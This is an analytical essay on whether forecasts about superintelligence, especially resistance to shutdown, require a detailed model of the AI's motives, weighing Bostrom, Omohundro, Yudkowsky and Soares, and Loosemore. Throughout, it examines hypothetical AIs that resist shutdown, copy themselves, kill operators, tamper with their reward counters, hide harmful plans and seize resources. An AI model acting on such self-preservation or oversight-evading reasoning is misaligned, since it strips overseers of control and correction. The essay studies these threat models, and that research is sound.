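# How Much Must We Know About an AI's Motivation to Predict What a Superintelligence Would Do?

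## What a model of motivation is, and which predictions need one

Forecasts about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive work, often depend on what such a system would want. One common forecast is that it will resist being switched off. Nobody has a superintelligence to test this on, so the forecast rests on an argument about motives. Such an argument needs some *model of motivation*, an account of what the system's goals or drives are, how they arose and how they lead to action. Researchers disagree about how complete that account must be. Some hold that facts true of nearly all goals are enough to support a prediction. Others hold that no prediction is justified until someone describes the motivation system, and a third group holds that forecasters have to infer motives from how developers trained the system.

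Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a reason to expect resistance to shutdown. If an agent has a goal that extends some way into the future, in many scenarios it can do more for that goal by continuing to exist. This gives it a reason to keep existing even if it places no value on survival itself. The argument applies whether the goal is curing a disease or counting grains of sand.

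Applying the conclusion to a particular system requires knowing a good deal more. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists what must be true of an AI before it would seek power in unintended ways, and most of these conditions also apply to resisting shutdown. The system has to make plans, act on them, and stick to them long enough to finish. Preventing shutdown has to be among the options it considers. It has to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period, since a system concerned only with finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes gains little from still running tomorrow. And resisting has to look better to it overall than complying. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that meet the conditions on planning and caring about outcomes, or something close to them, because a good artificial employee would meet them.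 He thinks the argument is much less clear for the last condition, even for a superintelligence.

### Goals, reward and training

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) uses the stock example of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. This AI would want to stay on, but only because that would lead to more paperclips. It could behave for years like an AI with survival as a final goal, but if shutdown led to more paperclips, it would accept shutdown, while the other AI might still resist.

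Developers of today's leading systems do not write such goals into them line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In *pre-training*, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and learns a broad base of information. In *post-training*, developers refine the model, partly with further examples chosen for a purpose and partly with reinforcement learning, giving positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The feedback may come from human judgements or from automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

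*Reward* is the score that carries this feedback. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that the training process uses the reward to modify the system so that it does the task better next time. The reward therefore explains why some behaviour became stronger, but not what the system wants, if it wants anything. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had fitted the training equally well, and the researchers could tell them apart only by changing the situation. This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

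Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a system's intelligence does not settle what its goals are. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. He allows for some exceptions. A system with too little memory could not hold very complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones developers will build, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal need not be easy in practice.

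The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a superintelligence would by definition reason about ethics far better than humans do. They conclude that it would see that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal. Häggström replies that an agent needs some standard for choosing between its present goal and a proposed one, and the standard it has is its present goal. If a paperclip maximiser were asked whether to care about ecosystems instead, it would work out which choice yields more paperclips, and would usually keep its goal. Bales and colleagues add that history includes people who threatened large parts of humanity without correcting their goals on moral grounds.

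Häggström's reply seems right for an agent with one fixed final goal that governs everything, including its thoughts about that goal. But saying that an agent has such a goal is already a claim about how its motivation works. Häggström observes that humans lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, and try out aims until one suits them. An AI built more like that might revise its goals often, and the orthogonality thesis does not exclude such an AI. Under the thesis, then, we cannot infer from an AI's high intelligence alone that it will be benevolent or that it will be hostile. A prediction about the off switch has to rest on something more than the AI's intelligence.

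### Five degrees of specification

Arguments about superintelligence differ in how much they assume about the system's motives. It helps to sort them into five degrees.

1. The system pursues some goal, and the forecaster knows nothing else about its motives. Bostrom's survival argument needs little more than this, provided the goal reaches into the future. Even this much is an assumption. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report the view of the researcher Eric Drexler that a largely automated process of AI research could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any goal-pursuing agent. They also report the worry that competing developers would find it hard to resist building agents anyway.

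2. The system maximises expected utility. It gives every outcome *o* a number *u(o)* and chooses the course of action *s* with the largest value of Σ *p(o | s)* · *u(o)*, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Suppose that a finished project is worth 1 to the system and an unfinished one 0, and that resisting shutdown raises the chance of finishing from 10% to 60%. Resisting then scores 0.6, complying scores 0.1, and the system resists. If the system instead gives 1 to every outcome in which it obeyed its operators and 0 to the rest, the same rule makes it comply. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is explicit that expected-utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. It is a substantive assumption about rationality, and it leaves the content of the goals blank.

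3. The forecaster has a probability distribution over the system's goals. To represent complete ignorance, Tarsney draws the utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules no utility function out. Take a toy case with three outcomes, one of which follows from shutdown while the system can freely choose between the other two if it stays on. Leaving ties aside, each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, so the system prefers to stay on in two cases out of three. With ten outcomes, nine of them open only to a running system, the figure is nine in ten. These figures describe random draws. Bales and colleagues point out that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably constrain the goals of real systems, which may or may not be typical of goals in general.

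4. The forecaster has an account of how training produced the goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a procedure in two steps. First work out which actions a given motive would choose: a motive to grab rubbish, for instance, makes the system reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. Then trace how those actions affect whether the motive survives training and still has influence once developers deploy the system. The persona selection model, on which a trained language model acts out a character that it learned to simulate, belongs at this degree too. Such accounts can leave several candidates standing. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. It also concedes that the model omits what reflection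 might do to a system's motives.

5. Someone has measured the goals in the system itself. A researcher might, for example, find the internal state that stands for shutdown, alter it, and watch whether the system's plans change in the expected way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts interpretability, the study of a model's internal components, among the methods under development for catching unwanted goals early. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret.

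The degrees are ordered roughly from less information to more, but a later degree need not include the earlier ones. A researcher could measure a strong aversion to shutdown in a system that is too inconsistent to count as an expected-utility maximiser. Even with better instruments, researchers can only measure systems that exist. To predict anything about a future superintelligence from these measurements, a forecaster has to argue that the measured goals will survive further training and a large gain in ability, and that argument probably also needs an account of training.

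### Four strengths of prediction

The sentence "it will resist being switched off" can carry claims of very different strength, and writers move between them without always saying so.

The weakest version of the claim is that a superintelligence *could* resist shutdown. One coherent description of a possible agent that resists is enough to establish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this kind of claim when it lists resisting shutdown among the behaviours that misaligned goals could lead to. The same report concludes that there is not enough evidence to determine whether and how the tendencies of today's systems would scale into a loss of human control.

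A forecaster can go further with a conditional prediction, such as that the system *would* resist being switched off if it had a long-range goal, understood the off switch and expected resistance to help it reach that goal. The forecaster can derive this without having seen any system, but it doesn't show how often the conditions hold.

To claim that the system *will probably* resist, the forecaster has to fill that silence. Write *R* for resistance and *C* for the conditions. Then

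P(*R*) = P(*R* | *C*) · P(*C*) + P(*R* | not *C*) · P(not *C*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the conditional prediction is 90% reliable and the conditions have a 20% chance of holding. The first term is then 18%, and making the conditional prediction certain would raise it only to 20%. The forecaster mostly needs evidence about P(*C*), which depends on what kind of motives the system has, and about whether the system might resist for some other reason.

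Carlsmith's essay illustrates what goes into such an estimate with an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has even odds of getting away with it, and would have to live on the run if she did. A forecaster who knows only that the money would be useful to her, as it would be to almost anyone, can say little about whether she will try. That depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how content she is with her job.

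The strongest claim is that the system will resist *to a catastrophic degree*, for instance by permanently disempowering everyone who could switch it off. Thorstad argues that writers often reach this claim too quickly. He splits the reasoning into three statements: that something would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Each is harder to establish than the one before. A forecast that a system will resist shutdown comes true if the system objects once and then complies, but this gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. Predicting a catastrophe would also require knowing how much weight the system gives to everything its resistance would destroy.

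The question is which degree of specification each strength of prediction requires. The first degree is clearly enough to predict what a superintelligence could do. People disagree about the other three strengths, and especially about whether anyone can predict what it will probably do without an account of training or a measurement.

### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

Bostrom thought we might be able to predict what a superintelligence would want even if we couldn't analyze its mind, and he gave three grounds for such predictions.

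One basis for predicting an AI's goal is the competence of its designers. If they can make a system stably pursue the goal they set, then anyone who knows who will build it and what they want from it can predict its goal before it exists. This would be a powerful method, but it is doubtful that developers can do this with systems they train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours a model will exhibit. The designers of the coin-collecting agent knew what they wanted, but the agent did not reliably pursue it.

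Another ground for prediction is inheritance. A digital mind copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after enhancement to superintelligence. Bostrom cautions that the copying or later changes could corrupt those motives. The ground as he states it does not cover today's language models, because they learn from human writing and are not copied from anyone's brain.

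Both of these grounds require knowledge of the particular system, either of its makers' aims and skill or of the human mind it was copied from. Bostrom's remaining ground, *convergent instrumental reasons*, requires no such knowledge. Some instrumental goals serve almost any final goal, so a forecaster can expect an agent to pursue them while knowing next to nothing about its final goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier described this idea in terms of "basic AI drives". An argument of this form is *goal-agnostic*. Bostrom holds that such arguments become more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons.

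Bostrom also cautions that the method predicts some of the agent's instrumental goals but not its specific actions, since a superintelligence could find routes that no human would think of. He remarks that software agents able to duplicate themselves may have little reason to protect any one copy or machine, so long as something with the same final goals carries on. Such an agent, for example, might let an engineer switch it off without protest because it had already started a copy elsewhere.

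## The view that predictions can be made without knowing an AI's goals

Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown. He chose chess because it sounds harmless, but his argument does not depend on the robot's goal being chess.

### Omohundro's drives

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) uses *drive* to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He has in mind a system with goals that can foresee some consequences of its actions and picks the actions it expects to serve its goals best. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) says he doesn't care what the goal is, or whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

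Omohundro starts with self-improvement. A chess robot that finds a better search algorithm will play better in every later game, so a single change helps for as long as the robot runs. A bad change would last just as long, so the robot has a reason to study its own workings before altering them. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent this by locking the robot out of its own code, since a capable system would treat the lock as a problem to solve. He also doubts that a built-in aversion to self-modification would work, because the robot could build a separate assistant to run the better algorithm.

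Omohundro expects self-improving systems to move toward maximising expected utility, because a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, states their goals clearly and lets them weigh one goal against another. A robot that expects to keep rewriting itself needs a clear statement of its goals, or a later rewrite might lose them. If it likes both chess and draughts, it also has to decide how much time to give each. Omohundro adds that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function can waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling between them forever. Researchers disagree about how strongly real systems would be pushed toward maximising expected utility.

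The next drive is to protect the agent's own utility function. Omohundro imagines an arsonist who wants to alter a book-loving agent so that it loves burning books. The altered agent would spend its future destroying what the present agent values, so the present agent will go to great lengths to stop him. But an agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter. It might also add a taste for revenge and show it to opponents to deter attacks.

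Agents would also want to keep their measure of success accurate. A chess robot needs an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to win games, raising the counter without playing achieves nothing, and a robot that understands itself will guard against this. Omohundro then describes a chess robot that evolved without access to its own internals, and whose goal became "make this counter as high as possible". While the counter tracked real wins, this robot would have behaved like one that wanted to win. Once it gains access to its internals, it will raise the counter directly and ignore the chessboard. Something similar happened in Eurisko, a learning program from 1976, where one rule earned a very high score by listing itself as a contributor to other successful rules. So for this drive at least, the prediction depends on how the goal arose.

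Self-protection takes the fewest steps to explain. A chess robot that no longer runs wins no games, so that future has very low utility for the robot, and it will try to avoid it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble understanding this. A time limit in the utility function might not prevent this behavior, because the robot would then have a reason to build helpers without the limit. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a robot that believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and a utility function that counts only chess wins gives murder no negative weight.

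The remaining drives concern resources. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy, and having more of them would help with almost any goal. The chess robot could spend money on books and tutors and use extra processors to search more deeply. It could get resources by trade and exploration or by theft and fraud, and the chess goal alone does not rule out stealing. Omohundro also expects systems to use their resources efficiently, which he thinks would be mostly good.

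He doesn't claim that every advanced AI will behave like this. His warning about the robot begins "Without special precautions", and the precautions he proposes are to give such systems cooperative goals and to surround them with laws and enforcement. The robot becomes a killer because its utility function contains only chess, which is a detailed fact about its goals. To apply the argument to a real system, a forecaster needs some reason to think that neither its designers nor its training added the missing terms.

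Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises a different objection, that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so extra computing power will never lead it to consider the plug in the wall. This seems right about a program that searches only chess moves. Omohundro's robot is different because he stipulates that it plans actions in the world. The objection does show that knowing a system "plays chess to win" isn't enough to predict what it will do, and that the forecaster must also know what options the system considers. Carlsmith likewise requires that preventing shutdown be among those options.

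### Bostrom's convergence thesis

According to Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, attaining any of several instrumental values would raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. He discusses five and describes circumstances in which the reason to pursue each one weakens. He dislikes calling them "drives" because the word suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

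| Instrumental value | Why it would help with most final goals | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | Copies with the same goal can carry on |
| Keeping final goals unchanged | A future self with the same goal will pursue it | Changing the goal would win trust, please others or save memory |
| Better thinking | It leads to better decisions | Good advice is available, or thinking costs more than it gains |
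| Better technology | It gets more out of the same inputs | Development costs too much, or the agent has no use for the result |
| More resources | An agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything | The agent lacks the technology to use them, or rivals already hold them |

The thesis applies only to certain goals and certain situations. It would not cover an agent whose only final goal was to stop existing as soon as possible, because survival would not help that agent. To show why situations matter, Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. People might be able to arrange things so that this agent's best way to get more decimals is to behave well and promote human welfare. If destroying humanity would later yield more decimals, he expects the agent to turn hostile at once, though its final goal has not changed. Even a forecaster who knew everything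 about this agent's goal would therefore also need to know which actions would succeed in its situation.

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a seemingly modest goal could have reason to acquire unlimited resources. An agent that maximises expected utility and wants exactly 32 paperclips can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it can keep using more resources to check. An agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos for computers and defences. Mature technology would make expansion easy, since a single self-reproducing probe could start it, and even a tiny benefit might then be reason enough to expand.

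Bostrom's reply widens the range of goals that favour seizing resources, but he says the agent keeps checking its paperclips only as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. As the extra checks become less valuable, even a slight preference for leaving other people's property alone could end them. So his reply works for an agent that has nothing else it would rather do, and a forecaster can't tell whether a system is like that from knowing that its main goal is small.

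### Predicting who wins

Another argument relies on the fact that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict who will win. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates this in its teaching material with a game in which the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen quickly checkmated Bill Gates. Gates knew that he would lose but not how. The same material describes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose makers knew that it would try to win but could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as it did. CeSIA calls this *Vingean uncertainty* and cites Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence.

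The prediction that Carlsen will win uses three facts: he is the much stronger player, the rules define winning, and he wants to win. If we didn't know that he wants to win, we could infer little about the result from his skill. A grandmaster playing his young daughter may want her to enjoy the game, and may be skilful enough to lose on purpose without her noticing. A forecaster is confident of a superintelligence's skill but doesn't know its goal.

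Defenders of the argument extend it to unknown aims by appealing to convergence, which lets us recognise a means without knowing the end it serves. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of finding a huge alien structure with superconducting cables that carry high-voltage currents. Even without knowing whether the aliens were making cars or computers, we would conclude that somebody built it for a purpose, since many kinds of efficient manufacturing require moving resources through stable pipes and cables.

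In the alien case, however, the explorers have already seen the cables and infer that there was some purpose. Someone forecasting a superintelligence starts by assuming it has some purpose and has to infer means that nobody has seen yet. This is harder, because the forecaster has to think of the right means and be confident that the unknown purpose calls for them. Chess again illustrates when this works. Someone who didn't know whether a strong player was trying to give checkmate or to capture as many pawns as possible could still expect the player to hold on to the queen, which is useful for both. But in a variant where the first player to lose all their pieces wins, a strong player has no reason to keep the queen safe. The forecast about the queen is good if the forecaster has grounds for thinking that this variant is unlikely.

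Correctly predicting the means a superintelligence would use is not enough to predict what would happen to humans. A defender of this view also has to argue that humans do badly in nearly all the outcomes a superintelligence might aim at.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that predictions about an AI can be made without knowing its goals. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that humans will, by default, lose control of superhuman AI. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains how three of the book's chapters fit together. They argue that as AIs become more intelligent, they will take more initiative and pursue ends of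 their own. These ends will be strange and at least slightly different from what anyone asked for, and small differences will be enough for an AI to prefer a world without humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe behaviour, not feelings. In the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They expect systems that can do sufficiently impressive things to have this property. According to a related forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, AI showed little want-like behaviour when it was also still poor at tasks such as novel large-scale engineering. The reasoning is that large projects run into problems nobody foresaw, so a system that completes one must repeatedly find ways around them to reach its goal.

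They support the claim about strange ends by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but most people do not try to maximise their genetic fitness. The supplement notes that even wanting children isn't quite the same as wanting to maximise fitness. In another of the book's examples, which a student retells on a class blog at Bucknell University, an alien tries to guess what treats hominids would come to like. The alien knows that they hunt and gather, but would never guess ice cream.

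The example shows that knowing what a process selected for may not reveal the exact tastes it produced. It is less convincing as evidence that nothing can be predicted. An alien who knew that sugar and fat were scarce and valuable to our ancestors might well have predicted that we would like both. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that such a rough prediction doesn't help, because whether humans do well depends on the details. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* similarly claims that training an AI on its behaviour will not be enough to specify its final goals precisely.

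*Resources for Chapter 5* gives two central reasons why a near miss would be so bad: humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. A page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, addresses the hope that a little care would be enough. Suppose an AI had millions of preferences, and one of them was for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for that. It might hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They argue that many things would count as caring about humans a little, and few of them lead to a future that humans would want.

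We can write the structure of this argument as a sum over possible goals *g*, where *L* stands for humans losing out:

P(*L*) = Σ P(*g*) · P(*L* | *g*).

We don't need to know which goal the system has if P(*L* | *g*) is high for almost every goal that could plausibly result. Suppose that goals which leave room for humans have a combined probability *w*, and that humans lose out with 95% probability under any other goal. Then P(*L*) is 0.95 · (1 − *w*), which is about 94% if *w* is 1% and about 48% if *w* is 50%. So the confident forecast requires *w* to be small, and *w* depends on what training tends to produce.

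Longtime thinkers on this question disagree about how narrow the target is. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant argues that it doesn't take a very rare form of caring to help someone without doing something they would consider as bad as murder. Most people who wanted to help others would ask them, learn that they don't want to be murdered, and not murder them. If an AI's care for humans included asking them and respecting the answer, many of the supplement's bad cases would not occur. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that in principle an AI could aim at whatever humans are trying to do, without anyone listing every human value, but they think this is far beyond present training methods.

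Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what a superintelligence would want, but they do have a model of how its motives would arise. Training rewards performance, and enough training produces a system that steers toward outcomes. It also leaves the system with drives that went along with good performance, which the trainers neither chose nor can foresee. These drives then distort one another, so a wish to preserve humans might become a wish to preserve edited humans. Reflection does not remove the strange drives. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an AI that wants to bake 300-metre-tall cheesecakes notices that wanting this leads to such cheesecakes, which by its own standard is a good reason to keep wanting it.

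The model also includes a guess about where preferences come from. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that an AI wouldn't absorb a preference for free people getting what they want, even though the idea is in its training data, because they think the human habit of picking up values from our surroundings may come from peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. They also doubt that such a preference would survive reflection even if an AI did absorb it.

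The argument is not fully goal-agnostic, because it relies on the claim that training will fail to give an AI the intended goals, though it does not specify which goals the AI will have instead. Someone could accept everything Omohundro and Bostrom say about means that are useful for many different goals and still reject the forecast, because they think training gets close enough to the intended goals or that a system can absorb decent values from human writing.

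### What the view assumes

All these arguments require the system's goals to stay fixed long enough to be worth protecting. Omohundro expects self-improvement to produce such goals, but the system he describes already has goals definite enough to guide its rewriting. He also allows that a mind made of parts with different aims might remain stably divided, though he sees pressure toward a single utility function. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from capability instead. Todd explains in *Why AI won't do what we want by default* that a chess AI has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves make winning more likely. In that sense, any system that is good at long tasks has goals. But a system could pursue each task persistently and carry nothing over to the next. It might resist interruption during a task but not resist shutdown afterwards.

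The forecast of catastrophe also requires that goals close to the intended ones be rare or hard for training to reach. These are separate claims, since goals that are rare among all possible goals could still be easy to reach if developers can steer training toward them. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they have not settled: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what they say, but also finds that the book proves a fair bit less than it states.

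Finally, the system's other aims must not outweigh the convergent ones. An AI that could steal a data centre to calculate more decimals of pi might see the benefit and still care more about not stealing, like the employee in Carlsmith's example. Thorstad draws a related distinction between what is useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue, and Gallow considers the extreme case of a superintelligence about whose desires we know nothing.

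## The view that no prediction holds without a description of the motivation system

Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it ranks every outcome by chess wins and acts on the ranking. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects that forecasts like this one assume a particular kind of machine, and that nobody has built one with anything close to human-level general intelligence. He therefore thinks it makes little sense to call the behaviour of such machines inevitable.

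Loosemore discusses three scenarios. In Omohundro's, an AI takes resources without regard for anyone's safety. In another, an AI with the goal of making people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip, or rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting in jars. In the last, an AI fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces because they count as happiness under its goal. Loosemore points out that if a person seriously proposed the jars, most of us would doubt that person's sanity. To accept the scenario, we would have to believe that a machine too intelligent for anyone to stop would propose the same thing.

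### The design that the scenarios assume

Loosemore calls the design "Canonical Logical AI". Its knowledge consists of separate symbols, each standing for something identifiable in the world, and rules of logic combine the symbols into statements. A separate motivation component stores goals as written statements, breaks them into subgoals, and uses a utility function to compare possible states of the world. The result is an expected-utility maximiser with an explicit goal.

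Loosemore thinks the scenarios also assume that the machine never questions its reasoning once it has reached a conclusion, an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". If the programmers tell the AI that its dopamine-drip plan comes from a design error, the scenario can continue only if the AI replies that it doesn't care. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it has to cut some searches short. Loosemore argues that no coherent system could know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the argument posted on the forum LessWrong in 2015, adds that a machine that ignored the evidence against the drip would probably have ignored evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become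 superintelligent.

Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which a system settles into the state that best satisfies many weak constraints together. People seem to read a smudged word this way. They pick the reading that best fits the letter shapes, the neighbouring words and the sense of the sentence, even if one letter looks wrong. Loosemore expects motives to work like this too. The wish to make people happy would be one constraint among many, and a plan to force drips on everyone would conflict with most of the others, so no single badly written goal could control the system's behaviour. He counts about seven billion working general intelligences of the swarm kind, all of them human, and none of the logical kind.

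If he is right about human thinking, those seven billion show that general intelligence does not require an explicit utility function. They say less about what a machine of this kind would want, because people got their particular constraints from evolution and upbringing. A machine could use the same mechanism with different constraints. It could also behave much like a utility maximiser. If *vᵢ(a)* is how badly plan *a* violates constraint *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that constraint, a system that settles on the plan with the smallest total

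*V(a)* = Σ *wᵢ* · *vᵢ(a)*

chooses the same plan as one that maximises −*V(a)*. Loosemore says that a swarm system would not rely on explicit calculations of this sort, but its choices could still match them. To predict those choices, a forecaster would need to know the constraints and their weights.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on smiling faces

The smiley-face scenario comes from a dispute between Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky that began in 2006. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and a superintelligence whose goal is based on the network's classifications. The network was not trained on molecule-sized smiley faces and might classify one as a smiling human. An AI with advanced nanotechnology could then fill the galaxy with these tiny faces. The AI would seem to work well during development and fail only after it became smarter than its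 programmers.

Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Loosemore finds this reply quite reasonable.

But the AI in the scenario doesn't need to confuse smiley faces with happy people. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.95 to a crowd of happy people and 0.99 to a heap of tiny smiley faces. As long as the AI can't make the tiny faces, it gets the highest score by making people happy. Once it can, it gets a higher score by making the faces. It would make them even if it knew they weren't people, because the score comes from a network that stopped learning long ago. Hibbard's objection would succeed against a different design, in which the goal refers to the AI's own concept of happiness and improves as the AI learns. To resolve the dispute, we have to know how the AI's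 goal connects to the rest of its knowledge, not just how intelligent it is, so Loosemore's demand for a description of the design seems right here.

Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect classifier would not be enough. An AI that correctly rejected every imitation would still turn all available matter into as many smiling human faces as possible. In that case, the designers chose the wrong thing to maximise.

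The two sides also disagree about whether the AI would check its goal with its makers. Yudkowsky warned against imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent that reads its own code and overrules whatever the programmers got wrong. Loosemore answers that checking needs no ghost, because programmers can add code that compares the AI's plans with their stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but added that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check before acting would rewire their brains first. He suspects Yudkowsky of quietly placing efficiency above every other directive. In the forum version, Loosemore says that if the designers make efficiency a goal that always ranks below the others, the argument for the scenario disappears.

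A toy case suggests that reordering the priorities is not enough. Suppose a forced drip produces 10 units of happiness and ordinary help produces 6. An AI that counts only happiness chooses the drip. If it subtracts 8 units whenever people object, the drip scores only 2, so the AI chooses ordinary help. But the AI might also be able to alter people first so that they no longer object. The drip would then score 10, and it would be allowed even if avoiding objections ranked above any amount of happiness. To rule out this plan, the check for objections must also require that people, as they are now, consent to being altered.

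Loosemore seems to have a check of this kind in mind. It is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's example of an AI told to *maximise* satisfaction, because programmers could in principle write a check that isn't a quantity to maximise. But they would then have to say which ways of influencing people the check covers.

In the comments on the forum version, one reader objected that the AI would have to translate its plan from its own concepts into human ones before anyone could approve it, and that a system able to do this reliably would already have solved most of the safety problem. Loosemore answered that the AI would ask whether a plan would force anything on anyone. If it might, the AI would consult people, and it would not force anyone to go through with a plan that anyone objected to. People would refuse a plan that even experts couldn't understand. This procedure works better for plans that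 people find obscure than for plans they wrongly believe they understand.

### Knowing what the designers meant

The most damaging reply to Loosemore is that a system can understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. A commenter on the forum version of Loosemore's argument imagines programmers who try to write "benevolence" into an AI but produce a formula, B001, that differs from what they meant. The AI may work out that they would have preferred another formula, B002, but it has no reason to switch because it maximises B001.

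Loosemore objected that this repeats the standard story his essay set out to refute. He had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and the gap between that sense and the code was his whole subject. Another commenter then pointed out that his argument needs both senses. Loosemore had found it inconsistent for a superintelligence to believe that benevolence might involve forcing people to do something violently against their will, but neither sense alone produces a contradiction. If "benevolence" means B001, the AI may hold that belief and be correct. If the word has its ordinary meaning, the AI's actions are no evidence that it holds that belief, because it was pursuing B001 all along.

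This also weakens the argument from fallibility. An AI can be uncertain about facts, including facts about its own reasoning, without being uncertain about its final goal. An AI with a bad goal also need not have been incompetent from the start. Almost any goal gives it a reason to correct a factual mistake, such as overestimating the strength of a bridge that then falls, but having a goal its designers regret is not a mistake by its own standard. The designers may notice and correct the goal, and most laboratories would step in if an AI kept proposing drips. But they might see nothing wrong while the AI is too weak to carry out the bad plan, or if it has learned to hide such plans.

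Loosemore also makes his own prediction, that a logical AI would discover the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm system, with the checking code in as secure a place as possible. He is fairly confident about this, although he denies that the critics' scenarios are credible. An AI might well want to make its reasoning more stable, but it could do so by adding sanity checks about facts and then pursue B001 more reliably than before. It would correct B001 as well only if it already wanted its goal to match the designers' intentions, and Loosemore doesn't establish this premise about its motivation. He told commenters that he had not described swarm relaxation in enough detail to address how such a system would correct itself, and by his own account nobody had built one.

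His demand for an explicit design is more defensible than this prediction, though in a milder form than he gives it. A conditional forecast has to describe only the features it uses. Omohundro's assumes only that a system ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, not that it uses logical symbols. The demand is stronger against a forecast about a real AI, because the forecaster then has to show that the AI has these features.

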